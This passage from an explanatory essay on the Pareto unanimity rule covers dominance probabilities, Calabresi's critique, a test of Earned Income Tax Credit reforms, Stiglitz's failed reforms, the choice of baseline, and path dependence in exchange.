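Indifference also makes dominance more likely, because an indifferent person never blocks a change. If a thousand people have a say over the courtyard but only the three neighbours care about it, the dominance probability is 1/4, the same as if only those three had a say. If the change affects only 100 of the 1,000 people in the earlier example, the chance that nobody objects rises from 0.00004 to 0.37.

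Suppose next that each of twenty people is indifferent between x and y with probability 0.9 and otherwise equally likely to prefer either one. Each person then finds x at least as good as y with probability 0.95. The probability that x dominates y is 0.95²⁰ − 0.9²⁰, where the second term removes the case in which all twenty are indifferent. Doubling this, since y is equally likely to dominate x, gives a 0.47 probability that one option dominates the other. That probability falls to about 0.01 for 100 people and practically zero for 1,000.

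Jacobovic and Zuk study ties that come from coarse scores. In one of their cases, each person simply approves or disapproves of every option with equal probability, so a person is indifferent within half of all pairs. One of two options then dominates the other for five people with probability 0.41, compared with 0.06 when there are no ties. For 1,000 options, the threshold at which a particular option becomes safe moves from about seven people to about twenty. (Their theorem counts an option as beaten even if another merely equals it for everyone, but their calculations suggest the same threshold for ordinary dominance.)

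Some of this extra dominance may be spurious. A ballot that offers only "approve" and "disapprove" records a tie between two approved options even when the voter clearly prefers one. A group can therefore find more apparent unanimous improvements by asking less precise questions, but the people whose objections were not recorded will still be worse off.

### Criteria in place of people

The arithmetic is the same when one person compares options by several criteria, as in Sen's example of flats that differ in size and rent. If two flats differ at random on ten independent criteria, the probability that one is better on all ten is 1/512. Someone who refuses to trade any criterion against another is like a committee of ten in which every member has a veto.

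Engineers face this problem in practice when they design for many objectives, such as cost, weight and safety. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, derive the same probability, 1/2ᵐ⁻¹ for m objectives, and add that positive correlation between objectives raises it and negative correlation lowers it. They then count undominated solutions in artificial test problems. Each solution consists of ten yes-or-no choices, so there are 1,024 possible solutions, and a solution's score on each objective is the average of random values assigned to its choices.

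Fewer than 5 per cent of the solutions were undominated with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99 per cent with twenty. O'Neill's formula, applied to 1,024 options, gives less than 1 per cent, about 40 per cent and 99.9 per cent for the same numbers of objectives. The overall pattern is close, although the test problems are not quite random menus, since solutions that share nine of their ten choices will have similar scores.

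A popular kind of search algorithm in engineering therefore works poorly when there are many objectives. These algorithms generate many candidate designs, keep the ones that no other candidate dominates, and vary those to produce the next generation. With twelve or more objectives, over 90 per cent of the solutions in a random sample were undominated, whatever the size of the sample, so the test does little to help the algorithm choose between candidates. A traditional alternative is to combine the objectives into a single score, for example by giving each a weight. This raises few problems for an engineer, because the weights express what one client wants. For a group of people, it requires the comparisons between persons that the Pareto rule was meant to avoid.

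If three people each apply five criteria and refuse to trade any of them off, a change has to pass all fifteen tests. The chance that one of two random options dominates the other is then one in 16,384.

### The rankings of real people

Real preferences are correlated, and some are more common than others. Most buyers dislike high prices, and some films are popular with nearly everyone. In *Bottom-up approaches to achieve Pareto optimal agreements in group decision making*, Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues (2019) measured how much difference this makes. They collected 21 sets of real preferences, including rankings of sushi, ratings of films, votes in a Glasgow election, and preferences over the details of a party. From each set they formed random groups of three to nine people and compared the share of undominated options with the share O'Neill's formula predicts for a menu of the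 same length.

The undominated share rose with group size in every set but never reached 100 per cent, even for groups of nine. It usually rose more slowly than the formula predicts. The gap was smaller when people's rankings conflicted more, which Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues judged from the similarity between pairs of rankings. The average difference from the formula was 30 percentage points in sets with little conflict, 17 in sets with moderate conflict and 7 in sets with high conflict. Only two sets, one about a symposium and one about a tram, matched or exceeded the formula's predictions. For nine people, the formula predicts that about two thirds of the tram set's 972 options are undominated.

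Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because some rankings are more common than others. Ties probably contribute too, since the formula assumes there are none and the real data contain many. One of the low-conflict sets is a Minneapolis election with 477 options, and the typical voter presumably had no view about most of them. It is hard to tell how much of the 0.30 reflects agreement rather than a lack of opinion.

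Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues point out that if just two members of a group have exactly opposite rankings, no option dominates another, however much the other members agree, because any change that helps one of the two hurts the other. Exactly opposite rankings are rare when there are many options. But when people divide a fixed sum of money, any change that gives one person more gives someone else less, so no division dominates another.

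The largest groups in the experiments had nine members. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues thought the undominated share was still growing exponentially with group size, and they recommend searching for undominated options only in small and medium-sized groups unless conflict is low. Nothing in their data suggests that some options would still dominate others in a group of thousands. Some might if the group divided into a few blocs with similar interests, but that depends on the issue and can't be inferred from sushi rankings.

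Random-preference models are more reliable for the direction and speed of these effects than for any particular number. They show that the number of distinct interests matters much more than the number of people or options, and that a high chance of support from each person is weak evidence that everyone will agree. They cannot give the probability that a particular tax reform or road would harm nobody, because estimating that requires information about who would gain and who would lose.

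They also leave out the work that goes into a proposal. On average, only about one random option in a million would beat a given status quo for all of twenty people, so a group that searched at random would very rarely find one. But people who design proposals can ask who objects, find out why, and change the plan. For example, once Cleo's neighbours knew why she objected to the unlit garden, they only had to think of adding lamps.

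## Has any real policy passed the test?

All three neighbours prefer the lit garden to the car park, yet the cars are still there. Perhaps nobody has thought of lamps, or nobody wants to organise the work. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991), argued that there is always some such reason, and that it shows the improvement was never available.

### Calabresi's argument

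Calabresi counts people as worse off if a change damages anything they care about, even if they merely envy the winners or think them undeserving. If a change would make nobody worse off in this sense, nobody has a reason to object, so people who know about it and can make it will already have done so. When a change has not happened, either somebody expects to lose from it, or the people who would make it don't know about it or can't.

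Economists call many of these obstacles transaction costs. They include the expense of negotiating, ignorance of the benefits, the difficulty of compensating losers, and quarrels over how to share the gains. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that without such costs people would bargain their way to an efficient outcome from any starting point. This seems to imply that transaction costs keep society away from the Pareto set, or "frontier", and that a good law could move it there. Calabresi replied that transaction costs are costs like any other. Everyone would be richer if engines ran without friction, but that doesn't make a frictionless engine available. Ignorance and bargaining costs limit what people can attain in the same way, so he concluded that society is always at its attainable frontier or about to reach it.

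Calabresi applied the same reasoning to governments. He argued that people would already have adopted any feasible public scheme they knew of that harmed nobody. Any further deliberate change must therefore hurt somebody or depend on an innovation in knowledge, technology or organisation. Most innovations hurt somebody too, as the steam engine did through accidents. He concluded that nobody can attack or defend the status quo without judging whose gains and losses matter more.

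The argument works if "attainable" excludes everything that ignorance, delay or disagreement prevents, but then no observation could count against it. If a legislature unanimously adopted an improvement tomorrow, Calabresi could say that its members had learned something overnight, and he treats any delay between discovery and agreement as another transaction cost. His claim that society is always at the frontier therefore follows from how he defines the frontier. Despite his title, the claim doesn't make looking for improvements pointless. He accepts that it may be worth paying economists to convince everyone that a change would benefit them, just as it may be worth paying inventors. He objects only to treating the change as available before the economists have succeeded.

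The inference from objections to losses is weaker, because Calabresi counts as losers people who wrongly expect to lose and people who object only to keep bargaining power. Suppose Ben likes the lit garden but blocks it because he hopes the others will add a swing. The lit garden is still a Pareto improvement on the car park, despite his veto.

Economists can also treat some obstacles as fixed and others as open to change. In *The Private Uses of Public Interests*, Joseph Stiglitz (1998) cites a theorem he proved with Bruce Greenwald. It shows that when information is imperfect or markets are incomplete, some government intervention could make everyone better off, even after allowing for the costs of gathering information and setting up markets. Calabresi could answer that the political obstacles to the intervention are costs too. Whether an improvement is available depends on which obstacles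 we hold fixed, so a useful test has to specify them.

### How to test a tax reform

The most careful test of a real policy is by Bierbrauer, Boyer and Hansen (2023), in *Pareto-Improving Tax Reforms and the Earned Income Tax Credit*. They take people's skills and preferences as given and ask whether a government could change its income tax schedule in a way that benefits everyone.

In this model, a tax reform has a direction and a size. The direction is a function h of income, and in a reform of size τ, a person with income y pays τh(y) more tax, or less if h(y) is negative. The government returns any extra revenue to everyone in equal payments, and if revenue falls, it cuts everyone's payment equally. A small reform therefore benefits everyone if the extra revenue per person is larger than the largest increase in anyone's tax bill.

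If nobody changed their behaviour, no reform could meet this condition, because the extra revenue per person would equal the average tax increase, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. A reform can therefore benefit everyone only if it changes how much people earn. Someone who has already chosen the income that suits them best gains almost nothing by adjusting it slightly, but the government gets a share of any extra earnings.

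Bierbrauer and colleagues summarise the responses in a "revenue function", R(y). Suppose that 40 people in a group of 100 earn more than $5,100, and the government raises the marginal tax rate (the share it takes of an additional dollar earned) by one percentage point between $5,000 and $5,100. Each of the 40 owes $1 more. Ignoring the few people inside the bracket, this raises $40, or 40 cents per person in the group, so R would be 0.4 if nobody responded. But if some people then earn less or stop working, and this costs the government $50, it loses $10 overall and R is −0.1. The formula used for the tax credit is:

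R(y) = [1 − F(y)] − ε·y·f(y)·T′(y)/(1 − T′(y)) − ∫ f(z)·π(z)·T(z)/(z − T(z)) dz

The integral covers all incomes z above y. The first term is the share of people who earn more than y. The second is the revenue lost because people near y earn less, where f(y) is the density of people at that income, T′(y) is the marginal tax rate, and ε measures how strongly earnings respond to that rate. The third is the revenue lost because some people earning more than y stop working. T(z) is the tax they paid plus the benefits they gave up by working, and π(z) is the participation elasticity, the percentage of people at income z who leave work when their after-tax income falls by 1 per cent.

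If R is negative at some income, cutting the marginal rate there increases revenue and raises nobody's tax. If R is above one, raising the rate brings in more per person than the largest increase in anyone's bill, so the rebate more than covers it. Even if R is always between zero and one, a reform with two brackets may work. Suppose R is 0.1 at $5,000 and 0.2 at $6,000. The government cuts the marginal rate by one point in a $100 bracket at $5,000 and raises it by one point in a $100 bracket at $6,000. People who earn between the two brackets pay $1 less, and people above the second bracket pay the same as before. The first change costs 10 cents per person and the second raises 20 cents, so the reform raises a net 10 cents per person.

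Bierbrauer and colleagues prove that if no reform of one or two brackets works, no small reform works, however many brackets it has. Adding up the revenue from changing the marginal rate at each income gives the total ∫h′(y)R(y)dy. If R is smooth and ȳ is the highest income, integration by parts turns this into:

h(ȳ)·R(ȳ) + ∫ h(y)·(−R′(y)) dy

If R starts at one or less, never rises and never falls below zero, the expression is a weighted average of the changes in people's tax bills. The weights are R(ȳ) and the drops in R at each income, and any remaining weight goes to people with no earnings, whose tax does not change. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest change, so the rebate cannot compensate the person whose bill rises most. It can do so only if some of the weights are negative, which requires R to be below zero, above one or rising somewhere. In each of those cases, a reform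 with one or two brackets is enough.

### The tax credit of 1975

American welfare programmes of the 1960s gave single parents more generous benefits but reduced them as the parents earned more. Together with income tax, these reductions often took more than 70 cents of each additional dollar a single parent earned. In 1975 the United States introduced the Earned Income Tax Credit for working people with dependent children. The credit was 10 cents for each dollar earned up to $4,000, for a maximum of $400. It then shrank by 10 cents for each further dollar, reaching zero at $8,000. It therefore lowered marginal tax rates by ten points on earnings up to $4,000 and raised them by ten points between $4,000 and $8,000.

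Bierbrauer and colleagues estimated what R was for single parents in 1974. Their main calculation uses California's benefit rules for a parent with two children, an average participation elasticity of 0.58, and a value of 0.33 for ε. They found that R was negative between about $1,500 and $5,400, so cutting marginal rates there would have paid for itself. R was also rising between $5,000 and $6,000. The system was therefore not Pareto-efficient. A two-bracket reform could have benefited all single parents, even if nobody had entered or left work in response.

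The credit that Congress enacted did not pass the test. It raised nobody's tax bill, but it reduced revenue, and in the model all single parents bear that cost through a lower basic payment, including the roughly 31 per cent who had no earnings and so received no credit. The brackets were in the wrong places. The credit lowered marginal rates below about $1,500, where doing so lost revenue, and raised them between $4,000 and $5,400, where they were already too high.

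Whether the credit passed depends on how many people it drew into work. If the average participation elasticity had been above 0.84, the credit would have paid for itself and passed. Some early studies of single mothers found elasticities above one. A later study found much smaller ones, which would make the failure clearer.

The best reform, by their calculation, would have cut marginal rates on incomes between $1,246 and $5,748 and raised them on incomes between $5,748 and $10,250. Each percentage point of change in the rates would have funded an extra $12.60 per single parent, or $71 in 2021 money. For childless people the gain was about one cent each, so excluding them from the credit sacrificed almost no efficiency.

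In 1979 Congress extended the earned income tax credit to higher incomes, cutting taxes for people who earned between $4,000 and $10,000. Bierbrauer and colleagues found that this change was in a Pareto-improving direction, and the finding held under other assumptions about how people respond to taxes. Nobody in their model dislikes a tax cut that pays for itself, so a unanimous gain is possible even among so many people, whereas the coin-toss estimates would make it practically impossible.

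The 1979 expansion is therefore a real policy that passed the test, but only when counting the losses included in the model. In the model, people care only about their own consumption and the effort of earning, and their wages don't depend on how many others are looking for work. If the credit drew many single parents into low-paid jobs, it might have pushed down the wages of childless workers who could not claim it, and the calculation would leave out their loss. It would also leave out any harm to children who saw less of their parents, and the annoyance of taxpayers who disapprove of subsidies. The method also applies to a small step in a given direction, and a change of ten percentage points is not small.

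Calabresi could accept all of this. He wrote that if "worse off" meant only financially worse off, the status quo would not always be efficient. Under his broader definition, the expansion would fail the test if even one taxpayer resented it.

### Improvements that failed in Washington

Stiglitz joined President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers in 1993 and later chaired it. He had expected economists to be most useful in finding changes that harmed nobody, and was surprised at how often such changes failed.

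Stiglitz counts two successes. One was a simplified pension plan that freed small firms from most of the paperwork. The other was a government bond whose payments rise with inflation, which the Treasury first issued in January 1997. Bond traders opposed the bond, telling the Treasury that a similar British one had failed because people bought it for their retirement and then kept it, which earned the traders no commissions. By his account very few people stood to lose from the bond, but the Pareto rule requires that nobody lose, and he offers no calculation like the one for the tax credit.

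One failure involved publicly owned dams that sold electricity far below the market price. The Council proposed to let private firms bid for the right to add generating capacity and sell the extra power at market prices. Existing customers would keep the same amount of electricity at the same low price. They objected anyway, because the scheme would have made their subsidy visible and they feared that a later government would abolish it. No government could credibly promise to keep the subsidy, since it cannot bind its successors. Stiglitz doubts that such fears are always justified. But if these were, the proposal was a Pareto improvement only if we ignore the steps likely to follow it.

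The same problem affects compensation. American milk rules kept prices high, which hurt poor children in particular. Direct payments could have left dairy farmers better off than the high prices did, but they would have been more visible and so easier to cut. A single large payment would have protected the farmers from later cuts, but they could not have credibly promised not to lobby for the old rules afterwards. Proposals to pay workers displaced by technology raise similar doubts.

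A reform of Superfund, the American law on cleaning up toxic waste, failed for other reasons. One study found that only 12 per cent of insurers' spending under the law paid for cleanup. The Clinton administration negotiated a plan with environmentalists, businesses and insurers that would have hurt only the lawyers, and a House committee approved it by 40 votes to 3. Stiglitz writes that Robert Dole, who led the Republicans in the Senate, blocked it before the 1994 elections to deny Clinton a victory. After the Republicans won Congress, businesses held out for a better deal but didn't get one.

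Several of these proposals would have failed the Pareto test even without political manoeuvring. The Superfund plan would have hurt lawyers, and a plan to charge for air traffic control according to use would have hurt the owners of corporate jets, who paid almost nothing for it. Stiglitz calls such changes "near-Pareto improvements" and thinks a government should make them even though some people lose. If politicians' careers count too, any reform that wins votes for one party harms somebody, because another party loses votes.

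*Countering the Power of Vested Interests* (Stiglitz, 2017) returns to the puzzle and gives more weight to disagreements about how the economy works. Voters who believe that taxing the rich destroys jobs will expect such a tax to hurt them, even if economists think it would help them. Changing the proposal can sometimes satisfy both sides. Businesses may fear that a limit on carbon emissions will make permits ruinously expensive, while environmentalists are sure that it won't. If the government promises to issue more permits whenever the price passes a certain level, businesses are protected from high prices, and environmentalists concede only extra permits that they expect will never be issued.

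Stiglitz also suggests delaying a reform by ten years, because opponents who care little about the distant future may then stop resisting. The delay could win unanimous consent, but if the opponents were right that the reform would hurt them, they would still be worse off when it arrived.

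## What happens when the rule is silent?

When Stiglitz's proposals failed in Washington, the old arrangements stayed in force. A group that can't find a change everyone accepts can keep the status quo in this way, but it can also allow any undominated option or use another procedure to choose, such as a majority vote.

In the courtyard example, suppose the council forbids lamps, leaving the car park, the unlit garden and the playground. The garden is now Ada's first choice and everyone else's second, while Ben's first choice is the playground and Cleo's is the car park. No option dominates another, so the result depends on how the neighbours complete the rule and, for one way of completing it, on what the courtyard is now.

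| How the neighbours decide | Now a car park | Now a garden | Now a playground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | car park | garden | playground |
| Allow any undominated option | any of the three | any of the three | any of the three |
| Majority vote | garden | garden | garden |

The Pareto filter keeps the status quo. Allowing any undominated option makes the starting point irrelevant, but somebody still has to pick one, and could turn the car park into a playground, which Cleo likes least. This could happen even if lamps were legal, because the playground would still be undominated. A majority vote always produces the garden, but it overrides Cleo if the courtyard is now a car park and Ben if it is now a playground.

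People might still agree unanimously to a voting rule under which they can be outvoted. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue for this possibility in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They weigh two drawbacks of a voting rule. One is the harm that people expect from decisions made over their objections, which disappears only if everyone has a veto. The other is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises quickly as more people have to agree. Someone choosing a rule for many future decisions, without knowing which side they will be on, wants the rule that minimizes the two combined, and that rule may require less than unanimity.

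Suppose the neighbours expect thirty proposals, each worth £30 to two of them and costing the third £20, and that bargaining over compensation would use up all the gains. If everyone has a veto, all thirty fail. Under majority voting they all pass, and a neighbour who is on the winning side twenty times gains £600 and loses £200 on the other ten. Each neighbour only needs to compare their own gains with their own losses. But if Cleo foresees that she will lose every time, majority voting will cost her £600 and she should refuse it. The neighbours then also need a default for choosing a voting rule.

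### Whatever is in force stays in force

The filter's outcome can depend on the starting point even with two people and two options. Suppose person 1 prefers x to y, and person 2 prefers y to x. Whichever option is in force stays in force, because the person who prefers it vetoes the change. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing which option came first, not just how each person ranks them.

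Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, show the same dependence on the starting point in an economy where Smith and Jones divide a fixed stock of apples and bananas. Each vetoes any division they like less than their starting share, and the improvements are the divisions that neither vetoes. A different starting division produces a different set of improvements, although the set of efficient divisions stays the same. If Jones starts with all the fruit, no improvements are possible, since any change takes fruit from him. Glick and Lozada use this to criticize legal scholars who compare efficiency to the size of a pie and distribution to the way people slice it.

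Bossert and Suzumura's *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity* (2007) formalizes the filter. It describes each decision by a menu of options and a reference option on that menu. A choice is "non-deteriorating" if every option chosen is at least as good as the reference option. For a group, everyone must find the chosen option at least as good as the reference option, and the menu must contain nothing that everyone prefers to the chosen one. The paper excludes ties between different options, because if people could be indifferent between everything, any choice would satisfy the condition.

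This condition is much less demanding than having to choose an optimal or even a maximal option, but some behaviour still violates it. A person violates it by swapping y for x when y is the reference and x for y when x is the reference, because they would have to find each better than the other. A group faces a further restriction. If it moves from y to x, everyone must prefer x to y, so if it also moves from z to y when x is available, it has passed over an option that everyone prefers to y.

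A group that never leaves the status quo cannot violate the condition. An observer can always suppose that two members have exactly opposite rankings, so that the condition permits only the status quo. The group's choices alone therefore cannot show whether its members disagree or have not looked for improvements.

Bossert and Suzumura leave open what the reference option is. They mention the status quo, the option the group chose in the previous round, and the goods a person owned before trading. The formal condition gives no reason to choose one over the others.

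### Which baseline?

The reference option, or baseline, need not be the present state. Suppose a village has twelve buses a day, but the operator is losing money and will run only one from next year. The council offers a subsidy that would keep four. Under this plan, passengers would be worse off than they are today, but better off than they would be without it. If the law entitles every village to six buses a day, the plan also gives them less than they are owed.

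Each of these baselines has a problem. The present state is easy to observe, but it may be about to disappear. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and the operator has a reason to exaggerate the coming cuts. A baseline of just entitlements requires a judgement about what people are owed, and economists adopted Pareto's test largely to avoid such judgements.

The choice of baseline matters most when the present state is unjust. Glick and Lozada compare a society in which Jones owns Smith with one in which neither is a slave. Freeing Smith makes Jones worse off, so the Pareto rule ranks neither society above the other. If slavery is the baseline, Jones can veto abolition, and others must compensate him to get his consent.

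Britain made a payment of this kind. The 1833 act that abolished slavery in most of the British Empire provided £20 million for the slave owners. It gave the enslaved people no money and made most of them keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", largely without wages. The payment makes sense if the baseline is the law at the time, under which the owners were losing property. If the baseline is that people own themselves, the owners had no right to what they were giving up, and they owed compensation to the people they had enslaved. Mises Daily's *Utilitarian Free-Market Economics* reports that Benjamin Pearson, a member of the free-trade Manchester School, objected to the proposed compensation on these grounds, saying he had thought it was the slaves who should receive it.

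Even with slavery as the baseline, the act was not clearly a Pareto improvement. Taxpayers had to fund it, and some probably cared more about the tax than about abolition. A sale in which enslaved people bought their own freedom would pass the test more easily. Suppose a man's labour is worth £50 to his owner, and that once free he could earn £200 more than he needs to live on. Any price between £50 and £200 makes both better off. A sale at £199 would still be a Pareto improvement, although the owner can demand a price only because the law lets him keep the man.

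One can defend the £20 million as the cost of getting abolition through a Parliament in which slave owners had allies. That may have been a good reason to pay, but it does not imply that the owners deserved the money.

If people can change the baseline, they may also gain by making it worse before they bargain. Suppose Ada and Ben will have £40 each if they do nothing, and £100 between them if they cooperate. Ada won't accept less than £40, so Ben can get at most £60. Now suppose Ben first spends £5 on creating a nuisance that will cost Ada £30 unless he ends it. Without a deal, she will have £10 and he will have £35. If they cooperate and he ends the nuisance, they will have £95 between them. Ada will now accept as little as £10, so Ben can get up to £85. She would have vetoed the nuisance, but Ben didn't need her consent because the Pareto rule applies only to collective decisions.

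In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock consider a factory whose smoke damages the houses around it. They suggest that everyone could agree to tax the homeowners and use the money to compensate the factory's owners for installing equipment that reduces the smoke. The homeowners gain because the smoke is already there. But if firms can expect such payments, they have a reason to build smoky factories, or threaten to. Setting the baseline at a date before anyone expected payments would remove this incentive, but the group would have to agree on the date.

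### The case for starting from here

The economist Murray Rothbard defended a strict form of the unanimity test in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956). He argued that economists can say a change has increased "social utility" only if nobody is worse off, since any other verdict requires the value judgements that Robbins had excluded from science. He also accepted only actual choices as evidence of people's preferences. In his view, a voluntary trade shows that both people expect to gain, but what people say about their losses isn't evidence because they may be lying, especially if they expect compensation. Rothbard therefore rejected the idea that it is enough that the winners could compensate the losers. He thought they would actually have to pay, and he doubted that anyone could work out how much.

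Calabresi counted people who merely envy the winners as losers. Rothbard ignored them because they had not shown their loss through any choice. This allowed him to conclude, in the *Welfare Economics* part of the paper, that the free market always increases social utility and that no act of government can ever do so. His argument begins with a government that forbids a trade. The officials gain and the traders lose, so economists "can say nothing about social utility". Rothbard then infers that such interference can never increase it, but this inference fails for the same reason as Lemieux's case against intervention. His position is consistent only if he meant that economists can never prove an increase. Economists have argued about these conclusions for decades, and Fegley and Israel (2024) defend them against critics who call them false.

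Rothbard's treatment of cartels is also uneven, because he counts the producers' losses from a ban but not the consumers' losses from the cartel. When producers agree to raise their prices, consumers appear to lose. Rothbard argued that economists cannot establish this loss, because no observer can compare people's utility in one period with their utility in another. But he held that a ban on the cartel would demonstrably injure the producers.

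Rothbard later rejected unanimity as a foundation for policy. The Mises Daily text comes from his book *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), where he argues that a unanimous change is only as good as the situation it starts from, and that requiring unanimity preserves that situation. He wanted to start from just entitlements instead.

Buchanan's defence is more cautious, because he does not claim to know in advance which changes are improvements. In *Positive Economics, Welfare Economics, and Political Economy*, Buchanan (1959) treats a proposal as a hypothesis. An economist designs a change that might benefit everyone, including payments to those who would otherwise lose, and presents it to the group. Unanimous agreement supports the hypothesis, and any refusal counts against it. In a passage that Students For Liberty (2024) quotes, he explains that compensation is desirable because it is the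 only way to discover what counts as an improvement.

This partly answers Rothbard's worry about how much to pay. Someone who accepts £500 in exchange for a loss has shown by that choice that £500 is enough. A refusal is weaker evidence that £500 is too little, because the person may be holding out for more, like Ben with his swing.

Buchanan applied the method even to unjustified privileges. The economist Peter Boettke, writing in Liberty Matters (2013), agrees with him that when the status quo favours one group, reformers must take it as given and compensate that group for giving up its advantage. In an exchange with a critic, quoted in Mises Daily, Buchanan said that the status quo had no merit except that it exists, and that "we start from here not from somewhere else". In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he also denied that anyone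 could judge a community's legal structure by an ideal general standard.

Buchanan is right that people have to start negotiating from where they are, but that does not settle who should pay whom, or what should happen if they cannot agree. The reformers of 1833 had to start from a world with slavery, but they could still have demanded that the owners pay.

If negotiations fail, the status quo continues, which also has winners and losers. *The Rule of Unanimity* itself counts a failure to take beneficial joint action as a failure to remove a cost. Keeping the car park suits Cleo at her neighbours' expense, so that choice would also fail if it needed unanimous approval, as replacing the car park does.

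A defender of the status quo can reply that people plan around existing arrangements, and that nobody could plan if every arrangement ended unless everyone voted to renew it. This is a good reason to want a stable default, particularly where people have long relied on an arrangement. But applying it to the courtyard requires weighing the disruption of Cleo's plans against the garden Ada and Ben are missing, which is another comparison between people.

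## Does it matter which improvement is made first?

Even when a group agrees on its starting point, the outcome can depend on the order in which it makes changes. Under the Pareto filter, each accepted change becomes the new status quo. Anyone can then veto a later change that would take back what they have gained, so an early improvement can rule out others.

Suppose two people start at S, with payoffs (2,2), and can move to B (3,6), C (6,3), D (4,4) or E (5,5). The first number shows how well an option suits person 1 and the second how well it suits person 2. For now, only each person's ranking of the options matters, not the size of the numbers.

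| Option now in force | Moves that both accept |
|---|---|
| S (2,2) | B, C, D or E |
| D (4,4) | E |
| B (3,6) | none |
| C (6,3) | none |
| E (5,5) | none |

All four alternatives dominate S, so both people would vote for any of them. If they adopt B, person 2 will veto every later change, and if they adopt C, person 1 will. If they adopt D, they can still move to E but not to B or C. B, C and E are efficient, so no unanimous move leads from one to another. Person 1 ends up with 3, 5 or 6 depending on which proposal comes up first.

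### Two traders and twenty pieces of fruit

The same thing happens in trade, where there are many more possible moves. Suppose Ada has 8 apples and 2 pears, and Ben has 2 apples and 8 pears. Each values a bundle at the number of apples times the number of pears, so each starts with a bundle worth 16. They can divide the fruit as finely as they like.

Economists draw this situation as an Edgeworth box, which here is a square with sides of 10. They measure Ada's fruit from the bottom left corner and Ben's from the top right, so each point in the square is a complete division of the fruit.

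Suppose Ada has a apples and p pears. She would give up pears for a little more apple at a rate of p/a pears per apple, and Ben would do so at a rate of (10 − p)/(10 − a). If the rates differ, both gain from a small trade at a rate in between. At the start Ada's rate is 2/8, or 0.25, and Ben's is 8/2, or 4, so both can gain by trading. The rates are equal only when p = a, so the efficient divisions are those in which Ada has as many apples as pears. They form the diagonal of the box. Francis Edgeworth named the line of efficient divisions the "contract curve" in 1881.

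If Ada ends with t of each fruit, her bundle is worth t² and Ben's is worth (10 − t)². Each accepts only a bundle worth at least 16, so t must be at least 4 for Ada and at most 6 for Ben. Before any trade, they can reach every efficient division with t between 4 and 6.

Now suppose Ada first swaps 3 apples for 2 pears. She then has 5 apples and 4 pears, worth 20, and Ben has 5 apples and 6 pears, worth 30. Both have gained, but t must now lie between √20 (about 4.47) and 10 − √30 (about 4.52). If she had instead swapped 2 apples for 3 pears, her bundle would be worth 30 and Ben's 20, and t would have to lie between √30 (about 5.48) and 10 − √20 (about 5.53).

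| First swap | Value to Ada | Value to Ben | Efficient amounts of each fruit still open to Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 16 | 4 to 6 |
| 3 apples for 2 pears | 20 | 30 | 4.47 to 4.52 |
| 2 apples for 3 pears | 30 | 20 | 5.48 to 5.53 |

The two narrow ranges don't overlap. After either swap, Ada and Ben have little left to bargain over, and they would no longer both agree to the equal division, which a competitive market would produce here, because it would make one of them worse off. At the start, though, both would have voted for either swap and for the equal division.

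### Do small steps always reach an efficient point?

On a finite menu, a group that keeps making unanimous improvements must end at an efficient option. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (2011) proves the same for people who exchange indivisible items without money, provided that a deal may involve any number of people and items. The proof fails if everyone in a deal must strictly gain. Suppose Ada owns a ladder she never uses, and Ben wants it but has nothing to offer. Unless Ada is willing to give it away, she will keep the ladder and the outcome will be inefficient.

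With divisible goods, the steps can shrink so quickly that mutual gains always remain. Suppose Ada and Ben swap one apple for one pear, then half an apple for half a pear, then a quarter for a quarter, and so on. Every swap benefits both, but the total traded never exceeds two apples for two pears. Ada approaches 6 apples and 4 pears, worth 24 to her, although one more whole swap from there would give both of them 25.

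Convergence theorems have to exclude this kind of fading. According to Cassese and Pin (2024), in *Decentralized pure exchange processes on networks*, Hirofumi Uzawa and Frank Hahn showed in 1962 that trade in which everyone's utility rises converges to an efficient point under standard assumptions about preferences. In Cassese and Pin's version, the speed of trade depends on how much each person currently values a little more of each good, and some trade must occur whenever two people would swap goods at different rates. The sum of everyone's utilities rises as long as trade continues, but it cannot rise without limit because the goods are limited, and the process can settle only where no mutual gain remains. The proof uses the sum only to track the process, so nobody has to compare Ada's satisfaction with Ben's.

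These theorems show that the process ends somewhere on the contract curve, but the exact place depends on the path. Dognini (2025), in *Stochastic Non-Tâtonnement Processes and the Attraction Principle*, quotes Kenneth Arrow and Hahn, who acknowledged in 1971 that many exchanges may be possible at any moment and that no simple rule for choosing between them is clearly right. The mathematician Stephen Smale thought economic forces lacked the "Newtonian flavor" that would let one state determine the next, so he proved convergence for a whole family of paths at once. Dognini treats the path as random and uses simulations to find how likely the traders are to finish at each part of the contract curve. On that approach, even someone who knows Ada's and Ben's preferences and holdings exactly can predict only a probability distribution over where they will end up.

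### When trade in pairs gets stuck

Most real exchanges involve two parties, and a group can run out of deals between pairs while a deal among three is still available. *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities* (Goldman and Starr, 1982) gives an example with three goods, say apples, bread and cheese.

| | Holds one unit each of | Values at 2 per unit | Values at 1 per unit | Has no use for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
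| Ada | apples, bread | apples | bread | cheese |
| Ben | bread, cheese | bread | cheese | apples |
| Cleo | cheese, apples | cheese | apples | bread |

Ada wants more apples, and only Cleo has any to give. But Ada can offer Cleo only bread, which Cleo doesn't want, or apples, which Ada is trying to get. The other two pairs have the same problem. If all three trade at once, Ada gives her bread to Ben, Ben gives his cheese to Cleo, and Cleo gives her apples to Ada. Each exchanges something worth 1 for something worth 2.

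Feldman (1973), in *Bilateral Trading, Processes, Pairwise Optimality, and Pareto Optimality*, studied when trading in pairs is enough to reach an efficient allocation. According to Goldman and Starr's restatement of his main theorem, an allocation that no pair can improve is efficient for the whole group if everyone holds some of one good that people value. That good works as money. If all three people have some coins, each worth 1.5 to everybody, Ada can buy Cleo's apples for a coin, Ben can buy Ada's bread for a coin, and Cleo can buy Ben's cheese for a coin. Both parties gain 0.5 from each sale, and everyone ends up with as many coins as they started with.

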